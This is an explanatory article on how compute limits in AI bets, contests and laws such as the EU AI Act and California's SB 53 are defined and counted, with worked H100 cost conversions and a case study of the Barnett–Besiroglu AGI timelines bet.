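# Defining compute and hardware limits in bets about AI and in AI regulation

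## What can a compute limit measure?

A compute limit is a condition in a bet, a contest rule or a law that depends on how much computing power someone uses. Two forecasters might bet on whether an AI system will win a mathematics medal while running on a home computer. A contest organiser might allow every entrant twelve hours on four chips. A legislature might demand safety reports from any company that trains a model with more than a stated number of calculations. The AI industry calls this computing power "compute", which CME Group (2026), the Chicago derivatives exchange, defines as the processing power and hardware that machines need to train and run AI models. That definition covers both the machines and the work they do. Whoever drafts a limit has to choose which of the two to measure, and the choice affects who falls under the limit.

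### Chips, training runs and operations

Most AI computation happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw video-game images, which carry out thousands of simple calculations in parallel. The usual reference point is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA, which now also sells faster chips such as the B200. NVIDIA offers the main version of the H100 in servers of four or eight. Inside such a server, a link called NVLink moves data at 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 for the standard connection in ordinary computers, so eight linked chips can share a job far better than eight chips in separate machines. Operators connect servers into clusters, groups of chips that can work on one job, and house them in data centres, buildings with the necessary power and cooling. A data centre may hold one large cluster or the machines of many unrelated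 customers.

A developer trains a model by passing large amounts of text or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The developer pays for a training run once, but the total cost of inference grows with every question.

Computational work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. The two are easily confused because NVIDIA writes "teraFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second, while many researchers write "FLOPs" as the plural of FLOP. A drafter who means 10^26 operations but writes "10^26 FLOPS" has described a machine as fast as 100 billion H100s.

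### 10^26 operations in chips, time and money

American AI laws often set their training thresholds at 10^26 operations. That figure is hard to interpret without converting it into a number of machines.

The conversion starts with the speed of the chip, where the headline figure is too high by a factor of two. NVIDIA lists the main version of the H100, the SXM, at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a format common in training. In a footnote to the data sheet, NVIDIA explains that this figure assumes "sparsity" and that speeds without it are half as high. Sparsity is a shortcut that lets the chip skip parameters equal to zero in networks where those zeros follow a regular pattern. Large training runs rarely use it, so the figure to use is about 989 trillion. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a reference page on the university's own machines, also halves NVIDIA's figure.

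No real job keeps a chip at full speed, because the chip spends time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. For a large training run, 40% is a fair assumption for utilisation, the share of theoretical speed that the job achieves. Then:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That is about 70 million chip-hours, or 8,000 chip-years, so a cluster of 32,000 H100s would finish in three months. The figure depends on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation, the run takes 10,700 chip-years. With 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast, it takes 4,000. On the PCIe card, a slower product that NVIDIA also sells as an H100, it takes about 10,500.

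Multiplying the hours by a rental price gives a cost in dollars. Silicon Data, a firm that tracks GPU prices, put the H100's rental price at $2.77 an hour in early October 2026, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, an article on the planned Chicago market in computing capacity. At that price, 10^26 operations cost about $194 million. Customers who commit for longer have often paid less. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that one-year contract prices rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. On-demand customers can pay much more. The cloud company Nebius announced an increase from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, effective October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

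| Price used | Per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $119 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $165 million |
| Silicon Data figure, October 2026 (Al Bayan) | $2.77 | $194 million |
| Nebius on demand, October 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $316 million |
| Shortage of early 2024 (Al Bayan) | $8.00 | $562 million |

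These totals assume that a customer can rent 32,000 chips at the quoted rate. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU.

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* puts the chip's power draw at 700 watts alone and 1.37 kilowatts with the equipment around it. At the higher figure, the run's cluster of 32,000 chips would draw about 44 megawatts and use about 96 gigawatt-hours over the three months.

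### What each quantity catches and misses

A limit on total operations applies regardless of where or how quickly the work is done. 10^26 operations count in full whether a company performs them in one building over three months or at four sites over a year. The total doesn't measure how well the company uses those operations, and a team with better data or a better algorithm gets a stronger model from the same number. It also doesn't account for precision, since multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as one operation and so does multiplying two 16-bit numbers, although the latter needs much more circuitry. US export controls correct for this in their score for chips, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, because halving the bit length doubles the speed.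 Nobody can determine the total by inspecting a machine from the outside, so it has to come from the developer's records or from an estimate.

Speed, in FLOP/s, measures how much computation an owner could do in a given time, and an inspector can calculate it from a hardware inventory before the owner has run anything. But a speed limit doesn't cap total computation, because a cluster at a quarter of the permitted speed can complete the same training run by taking four times as long. The limit also treats an idle cluster the same as one that runs day and night.

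A limit on the number of chips has to define what counts as one chip. NVIDIA sells the H100 in SXM, PCIe and NVL versions, which reach about 989, 756 and 835 trillion 16-bit operations a second, respectively, without sparsity. An owner can divide one H100 into as many as seven instances with 10 gigabytes of memory each, and people would usually call a server with eight H100s one machine. Limits that name a product also become outdated quickly. Al Bayan notes that an hour on an H100 is no substitute for an hour on a B200, and that the Chicago exchange had to plan a separate contract for each. A clause can instead count H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same computing speed as a mixed stock of chips. It then needs to specify the H100 version, the number format and the conversion rate.

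Memory determines whether a machine can run a given model at a useful speed. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is too much for one 80-gigabyte H100. For models with up to 70 billion parameters, NVIDIA recommends a linked pair of NVL cards with 188 gigabytes between them. A memory limit is therefore a sensible way to describe a home computer, but compression can get around it. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks the same model to 35 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. A limit on memory per chip also doesn't prevent large training runs, since developers already spread large models over many chips.

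A time limit is easy to enforce, but by itself it does almost nothing to limit compute. A buyer with enough chips can finish the run of 8,000 chip-years in three months, and a buyer with four times as many chips and the skill to keep them all in use can finish it in three weeks. A time limit constrains compute only if the rule also fixes the hardware, which effectively makes it a limit on chip-hours.

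A spending limit combines chips, time and electricity in one figure and lets contestants choose their own mix. But compute has no single price. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* explains that different chips sit in different servers at different locations, customers rent them for different periods, and much spare capacity changes hands through middlemen on messaging apps. Price indexes help somewhat. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly weighted average that gives large cloud companies more weight than small ones, rejects implausible jumps and, for the H100, includes surveys of contract prices. Yet that index stood at $5.78 for the first quarter of 2024, when Al Bayan reports that H100 rents jumped to $8, and at about $2.80 in late 2025, when Al Bayan reports rents below $2. A dollar cap that names no index therefore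 leaves room for a dispute over about 40% of the budget.

A futures market may eventually supply a neutral price for compute. CME Group planned to launch contracts on October 5, 2026, each worth a month's rent of one chip. At that size, 10^26 operations would correspond to about 96,000 H100 contracts. But the US regulator's review period runs through January 8, 2027, according to Perpetuals.com's *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026), a press release from a company that supplies the technology for a rival market. A market price also would not remove the advantage that large companies have under a dollar cap. In SemiAnalysis's cost model, an H100-hour costs $1.17 at the rate for the largest cloud companies and $1.78 at the retail rate, so the same cap buys about 50% more compute at the lower rate.

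Electrical power is the quantity most visible from outside, because a large site needs a grid connection and cooling equipment. The distinction between speed and work applies here too, since megawatts measure a site's capacity and megawatt-hours measure the energy it has consumed. A drafter must also specify where to measure power, because a cap of 20 megawatts allows about 28,600 H100s if it covers only the chips, but about 14,600 if it also covers the equipment around them. Power measurements don't show what the machines are doing, and a fixed cap permits more computation as chips become more efficient.

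### Limits on training and limits on running

All of these quantities can apply to training a model or to running it. A bet that an AI system "on a home computer" will pass some test normally limits only what is used to run the system. Running a model takes far less computation than training it. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. The 10^26 operations of the training run above would be enough for about 700 billion answers of that length.

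Memory is usually the tighter constraint on a home machine, but small models fit easily. A model with eight billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up four gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold no matter how many chips the developer used to train the model. Building the system from scratch on that laptop is far harder, so a bettor who means that a hobbyist could do this has to state it in the clause.

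A limit on training alone has the opposite gap, because it leaves out the compute used to run the finished model. Users can let a model work on one problem for days, or run thousands of copies and keep the best answer, without adding to the training total. Restricting this use requires a limit on inference, set per answer, per task or per day. The choice of unit matters, since a cap of 10^15 operations per answer permits any number of answers. Hindustan Times reports that Brett Harrison, the founder of Architect Financial Technologies, which offers compute futures from an exchange in Bermuda, believes inference may prove easier to standardise than the underlying capacity. He is thinking of traders, but the same reasoning would favour contest rules written in tokens or in dollars per task, although a token from a large model takes many more operations than a token from a small one.

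### An event, a handicap or a legal trigger

The right quantity to measure depends on what the limit is for. In a forecast, the limit restricts nobody and can define the event being predicted, such as whether any developer will train a model with more than 10^27 operations before the end of 2027. The bettors need a figure that someone will publish by the settlement date. They also need some agreement about error, because an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of two cannot settle the bet when the true value is near the threshold.

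A contest organiser uses a compute limit to make winning depend more on method than on budget. The organiser can often supply the machine, and then doesn't have to rely on entrants' reports of how much compute they used. Four H100s running for twelve hours make 48 chip-hours, which yield about 7 × 10^19 operations at 40% utilisation and 1.7 × 10^20 at the theoretical maximum. Skilled engineers will get closer to the maximum. The organiser has to decide whether that advantage is fair, because a limit in chip-hours allows it and a limit in operations removes it.

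In law, a developer who crosses a compute limit typically takes on duties, such as publishing a safety plan, but commits no offence by crossing it. Developers have to be able to tell in advance whether a planned run will cross the limit, so it is better defined in operations than in rental price, which can rise by almost 40% in five months. Companies may also have a reason to stay just under the limit, so the definition has to cover evasions such as dividing one run into several.

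Bets can combine these uses. "By 2028 a model running on a home computer will win a gold medal" is a forecast about a contestant under a handicap, and it can fail to settle for two unrelated reasons. A capable model may exist that nobody has entered under those conditions, or a model may win and the parties may disagree about whether it ran on a home computer.

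## How is the compute behind a model counted?

Developers calculate the number of operations behind a model instead of measuring it directly. They can start from the arithmetic the model needed to process its training data, or from the arithmetic the chips performed while they were running. The two methods use different records and rarely agree exactly. Larger disagreements arise over which work to count, since developers also run experiments, generate data and keep adjusting the model after the main training run.

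### Counting from the model

Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the chips run text through the model to produce a prediction. In the backward pass, they calculate how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves. The forward pass takes the same two operations per parameter and token as running a finished model, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. Together they give a formula that appears both in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a research group's database of AI models, and in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act:

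C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens, going through them 164 times. The model therefore processed about 10 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.5 × 10^23 operations. A single pass would have taken less than 10^21.

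In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so P in the formula must be the number of active parameters, those that process a given token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 operations with active parameters, but 5.4 × 10^25 with all of them, which is 15 times too many. The mistake would also put the model above 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the AI Act presumes that a model may pose "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties.

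The shortcut is also less accurate for small models, such as the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model from which today's language models descend. Epoch AI counts that model's operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18. The shortcut gives about 9.5 × 10^18, mainly because it includes the parameters of a table that converts words into numbers, even though looking up an entry in that table takes no arithmetic. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the table is too small a share of the total to matter much.

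### Counting from the hardware

The second method uses the formula that the previous section applied in reverse:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip for the number format in use, and U is the utilisation. A developer who changes the number of chips during training calculates each period separately and adds the results.

Utilisation is often the least certain figure. Epoch AI puts it at 30% to 50% for large training runs. The Commission assumes 50% in its example of an image generator whose developer used 200,000 hours on A100 chips. At a peak of 300 trillion operations a second per chip, that comes to 1.08 × 10^23 operations, just above the Commission's threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model. At 30% utilisation, the total would be 6.5 × 10^22, which is below the threshold.

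Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that it released in July 2024, to allow a comparison of both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. The hours equal 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. With a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 40% utilisation:

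(1.11 × 10^11) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25

Across Meta's range of utilisation, the hardware method gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25, or 10% to 25% more than the count from the model. One likely reason is that Meta's utilisation figures describe chips during steady training, while the hours may also include interruptions and other work. Dividing the count from the model by what the chips could have done at full speed gives an average utilisation of about 35%. An outsider who knew only the hours and applied Epoch AI's range would get 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25. All of these figures lie between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American thresholds of 10^26, so the choice of method has no legal effect for this model.

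Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when the details are public, because that avoids guessing the utilisation. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, also describes the formula as more precise but accepts both methods. If a developer publishes neither the number of tokens nor the number of hours, Epoch AI may infer the compute from test scores, by comparing the model with others whose compute it knows. It advises researchers to exclude these estimates from studies of how compute relates to test scores, because they are already based on that relationship.

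### Number formats and a hidden factor of two

The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on large AI models, also applies no weighting in its threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the statute). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) provide some technical support for this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

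Under the rule, a developer that improves its efficiency by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double its compute count without spending more on hardware.

Very low precision is harder to fit into the rule. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that this could lower the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, which would reduce a count of 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^24. But they derive this discount from the energy each operation uses, so the result is closer to a measure of energy use than a count of operations. The Commission's guidelines do not allow this discount.

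Another ambiguity, which affects every model, is whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation or two. Chips usually perform both in a single instruction. Chip makers count this as two operations, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some software that measures a program's work counts it as one. The Commission's formula implies two. SB 53 has no formula, so a developer whose total is 1.5 × 10^26 under the usual convention of counting two could report 7.5 × 10^25 from its software and appear to be under the threshold. The usual convention is the better reading, but a drafter can remove the doubt by adding a short clause that specifies it.

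Developers also recompute intermediate results during the backward pass so that they don't have to keep them in memory. Recomputing everything adds the equivalent of a forward pass, which raises the work per parameter and token from six operations to eight. The Commission and the Forum leave recomputation out of the count because it saves memory without improving the model. A developer calculating compute from hardware use therefore has to exclude recomputation from its utilisation figure, or the total may be up to a third too high.

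### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, and a recital in the Act mentions pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The Commission decided that a complete list would be impossible, so it gave a general rule that providers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For its lower threshold of 10^23, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters, so one model can have two official totals.

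The difference matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts take only forward passes, but they may far outnumber the adjustments. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing one move in self-play took 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move took 10^11. Counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the operations. Erben and colleagues include the self-play because the positions were mainly useful to the version of the program that had generated them.

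Other methods add almost nothing to the total. The Allen Institute for AI made its Tülu 405B from Meta's Llama model, partly by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. By the same study's estimate, that stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, or about 0.001% of the 4 × 10^25 used to train the original model.

SB 53 expressly counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning, but their general rule seems to cover the compute used both to generate the model's attempts and to update the model. The guidelines exclude compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the attempts.

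Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generates for use in training. Under the Commission's rules for cumulative compute, a provider counts the forward passes used to generate this data, including data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The provider need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because others may be unable to tell that data from ordinary public text. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data because it can be used to train many models, as human-written text can. They acknowledge that the recital suggests counting it.

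### Experiments, teachers and merged models

Developers test many designs on a small scale before the main run, and some larger runs fail. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learned from it. It also excludes compute for safety tests and other evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum excludes compute for discarded versions because their parameters don't enter the final model. Under SB 53, the total covers "the original training run" and later changes, but the law doesn't mention earlier experiments.

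Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that developers should count all the compute they use on a project. They note that the Forum represents the industry's interests and consider its exclusions a loophole. Their approach suits a question about what a company had to spend to build a model, since experiments can be a large part of the cost. It suits a capability threshold less well, because a company that uses half its compute on failed designs doesn't end up with a stronger model than a competitor that gets the design right the first time.

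In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", which can acquire some of the teacher's abilities with much less compute. The Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total. If a company spent 4 × 10^25 operations training a teacher and 6 × 10^24 training the student, the student's total would be 6 × 10^24 plus the compute for any teacher forward passes that produced private training data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would also count the teacher's training compute. That is hard to do when the teacher belongs to another company that hasn't published the figure, and a popular teacher's training compute would be counted again for every student.

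A developer can also combine the parameters of several finished models into one. The Commission requires the provider to count the compute used to train all of them. Erben and colleagues agree for models that the developer averages together, but would count any shared ancestor only once. For models that become the experts of a larger mixture-of-experts model, they recommend counting only the largest of the individual totals. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 operations each would then count as 9 × 10^24, which is under the EU's threshold of 10^25, instead of 9 × 10^25, which is nine times the threshold. They concede that developers could use this method to hide compute by combining one large model with several slightly smaller ones, but defend it as the more practical default until a developer actually does this.

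The Forum counts models that a developer combines and then trains together as one model, and includes all their compute. It counts a chatbot and a separate safety filter as two models if they were never trained together, even if users only see them as one product.

### Changes after the main run

The Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after the main run starts as part of the same model's life, even after release. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations therefore crosses the 10^25 threshold if its original provider adds 2 × 10^24 a year later.

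If another company modifies the model, it normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The Tülu stage described above used less than a 25,000th of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning should stay below the one-third limit.

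If the company modifying a model cannot know or estimate the original compute, the Commission replaces the original figure with the relevant legal threshold. The limit is then a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. If Meta had published nothing about Llama, a company modifying it could have faced a limit about four times lower than the one based on the real figure. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same additional data takes more compute to process on a larger model. Training takes less compute when some parameters are frozen, meaning they are left unchanged. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter, instead of six.

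Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, with no one-third rule. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total exceeds 10^26 and the model is a frontier model under the law. The law is less clear if a second company does the reinforcement learning. It defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that this "person" has used or intends to use, which favours counting only the second company's own share when deciding whether it is a frontier developer. However, the reference to a "preceding foundation model" can support the opposite reading.

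### Published margins of error

The Commission lets providers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. They have to document their assumptions, and when they notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, they have to give the total to two significant figures. With an error of 30%, a reported 7.7 × 10^24 could correspond to a true total of 1.0 × 10^25, and a reported 1.4 × 10^25 to a true total of 9.8 × 10^24. For estimates between those values, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission goes by the estimate and expects a notification when it meets the threshold. Providers with a lower estimate have to keep monitoring their compute use.

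The Frontier Model Forum's figure of 5% covers only simplifications in the calculation, such as ignoring the word table and other minor parts of the network, which together may change the total by less than 5%. It doesn't limit the error in a developer's record of chip-hours. SB 53's definitions contain neither a counting method nor a margin. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them and consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

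Outsiders work with far wider margins. Epoch AI gives its estimates one of three labels, each meant to contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Epoch AI's label | Margin | Range for an estimate of 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 |

Even the narrowest range in the table includes 10^26. The label reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and training data size), so the compute estimate may be more certain than its label suggests. Epoch AI places OpenAI's GPT-4 in the last group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

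### One model on both sides of a threshold

Even perfect records would not settle every case. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, one trillion of which are private synthetic data generated by an older model with 400 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates four trillion tokens of attempts, and the company trains it on the best one trillion. A forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, and training takes six.

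| Work | Operations | Count following Erben and colleagues | Count following the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.4 × 10^24 | included | included |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | 0.6 × 10^24 | included | included |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | 0.8 × 10^24 | included | included |
| Generating the synthetic data | 0.8 × 10^24 | left out | included |
| Total | | 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 |

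The first count is 2% below the EU's threshold and the second is 6% above it. Both authorities could defend their counts, which differ by much less than the 30% error the Commission allows. If the company also spent 2 × 10^24 operations on failed experiments, the approach of Casper, Bailey and Schreier would give at least 1.26 × 10^25, before adding anything for the older model's training. As the exception for publicly accessible data is worded, publishing the synthetic data would lower the company's total under the Commission's rules to 9.8 × 10^24 without changing the model.

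If every line had ten times as many operations, the two totals would be 9.8 × 10^25 and 1.06 × 10^26, one below California's threshold and one above it. The Commission's guidelines specify whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts, but in California a court or regulator would have to decide whether generating the data was part of "the original training run".

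## How do bets and forecasting questions state a compute condition?

The parties to a bet usually have no regulator or court to choose between two defensible counts of compute, so they have to agree beforehand on the unit, whose figure to accept, and what happens if nobody publishes a figure.

### A billion-dollar training run

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Barnett and Besiroglu were responding to a post on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, whose author put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. They thought this was far too high and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

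They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would occur by January 1, 2026, at even odds, or by January 1, 2030, at 3:1 odds in their favour. Three milestones required scores of more than 80% in every subject of MMLU (a 57-subject multiple-choice exam), more than 90% on MATH (a set of competition problems), and more than 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS. The others included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher, and a low error rate for Tesla's self-driving software.

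The remaining milestone would be met if a credible estimate showed that an AI lab's training run for a single model had used either more than 10^30 FLOP or hardware that would cost $1 billion from competitive cloud vendors at the time. Training for self-driving cars did not count.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. At those odds, the 2030 bet was worth taking for Barnett and Besiroglu if they had more than a 25% chance of winning. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it.

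### 10^30 operations against $1 billion

The two arms were thousands of times apart. In 2022, the usual chip for large training runs was NVIDIA's A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 4.5 × 10^17 operations an hour. The three largest cloud companies charged roughly $3 to $4 an hour for one on demand. At $3:

10^30 ÷ (4.5 × 10^17) × $3 ≈ $6.7 trillion

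That is 6,700 times the bet's dollar threshold and about a quarter of US economic output in 2022. An estimate based on PaLM, a language model Google announced in the same month as the bet, is similar. Training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, which would have cost roughly $9 million to $17 million at commercial cloud prices. At the same cost per operation, 10^30 operations would cost $3.6 trillion to $6.8 trillion.

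Better chips have since narrowed the gap. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calculated that 10^26 operations on H100s using 8-bit numbers would cost $69 million, assuming $2 an hour per chip and 40% utilisation.

| Chips and prices | Cost of 10^30 FLOP | FLOP for $1 billion | Gap between the arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit, $3 an hour (2022) | $6.7 trillion | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6,700 times |
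| PaLM's chips at cloud prices (2022) | $3.6–6.8 trillion | 1.5–2.8 × 10^26 | 3,600–6,800 times |
| H100, 8-bit, $2 an hour (Clark, 2024) | $0.69 trillion | 1.4 × 10^27 | 690 times |
| H100, 16-bit, $2.77 an hour (October 2026) | $1.9 trillion | 5.1 × 10^26 | 1,900 times |

So only the dollar arm could affect the outcome. Barnett later noted that training compute had been doubling every six months. Starting from PaLM, a developer on that trend would reach 10^30 operations in 2031, after both deadlines. One commenter on the post expected a $1 billion run by 2030 but not a run of 10^30 operations. Assuming that prices fell by 30% a year, a FLOP threshold of about 6 × 10^26 would have matched the $1 billion threshold at the 2026 deadline.

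### The pricing rule

Barnett and Besiroglu specified how to calculate the dollar figure. In a dispute, the other party to the bet would name a training run that might qualify. Both sides would estimate its operations by a published method, look up the most recent prices at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon AWS for a chip capable of training the model, and use the lowest. They would then convert the cost into 2022 dollars with the US consumer price index.

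Cloud prices fall over time, so pricing an old run at later rates would understate its cost. If a run had finished more than two years before settlement, the parties would adjust its cost using either a credible estimate of the price decline or a flat 30% a year, whichever favoured the other side. For example, if a run finished three years before settlement and would cost $400 million at current prices, the 30% rate means dividing by 0.7 three times, which gives about $1.17 billion, so the run qualifies.

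The two-year cutoff creates a large jump. A run priced at $500 million is adjusted to $1.05 billion if it finished 25 months before settlement, but stays at $500 million if it finished 23 months before. The other party could object that the short version of the condition refers to prices "at the time", which suggests prices on the date of the run. The detailed rule refers to the most recent prices, and nothing in the terms determines which wording prevails.

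The rule also leaves open which kind of price to use. Cloud companies charge much less for machines they can take back at short notice, and they also charge less for long commitments than for hourly use. If a price of $1 an hour for an A100 had counted in 2022, $1 billion would have bought three times as much compute.

Whether Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, meets the condition could depend on whether contract or on-demand prices are used. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 operations and in July 2026 still listed it as the largest known training run. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that is about 350 million H100-hours. US consumer prices rose by roughly 10% between 2022 and mid-2025, which raised the threshold from $1 billion to about $1.1 billion. Grok 4 would meet it at a price above about $3.10 per H100-hour. The run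 would cost $600 million at the one-year contract price of $1.70 that SemiAnalysis reported for October 2025, and $1.6 billion at Nebius's on-demand price of $4.50 a year later. Neither SemiAnalysis nor Nebius is one of the three companies in the rule.

Barnett later listed the use of 2022 dollars among his careless mistakes, but didn't explain the problem. One weakness is that the threshold depends slightly on which month's dollars the parties use, because consumer prices rose by more than 6% during 2022. The choice of rental price affects the threshold much more.

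### The supercomputer that would not have counted

In March 2023, the British government announced that it would invest £900 million in a supercomputer. A commenter converted this to about $1 billion and told Barnett that he might be about to lose the bet. Barnett replied that the money had to be spent on a single training run, not a single supercomputer. The commenter then quoted "hardware that would cost $1bn if purchased" and asked whether a working machine would meet that condition. Barnett said no, because the detailed terms calculated the cost from the operations used in the run.

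Barnett was right about the terms as a whole, but the commenter's reading of the short version was reasonable. "Hardware that would cost $1bn" sounds like the price of buying machines, and only the detailed procedure shows that the parties meant rent. If the British machine had contained 20,000 H100s, renting them all for a three-month run would have cost about $120 million at $2.77 an hour each. A single run would have had to occupy the whole machine for just over two years to reach $1 billion. Barnett similarly said that a company that buys a $2 billion supercomputer and trains ten models on it would not necessarily qualify.

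The condition also specified "an AI lab", so the commenter would have had to argue that a government counts as one. A clearer version would have been "a training run whose compute would cost at least $1 billion to rent", with the type of price specified.

### The concessions of 2023

In the same exchange, Barnett said he was considering conceding early because he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory. He conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he didn't think he had lost yet. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in every subject. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, and they never had to apply the pricing rule.

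Their concessions ended the bet between the parties without establishing which milestones had occurred. Manifold, a prediction site where users bet mostly with play money, still had the question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* open in February 2025, when traders gave the pair an 8% chance of winning.

Barnett blamed himself for poor predictions on almost every milestone. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult. When he downloaded it, he found that about 80% of the problems required little more than standard methods. The previous best score of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. He had also misremembered the score for random guessing on MMLU and missed evidence that incorrect programs could pass the APPS tests. He still stood by only the dishwashing milestone.

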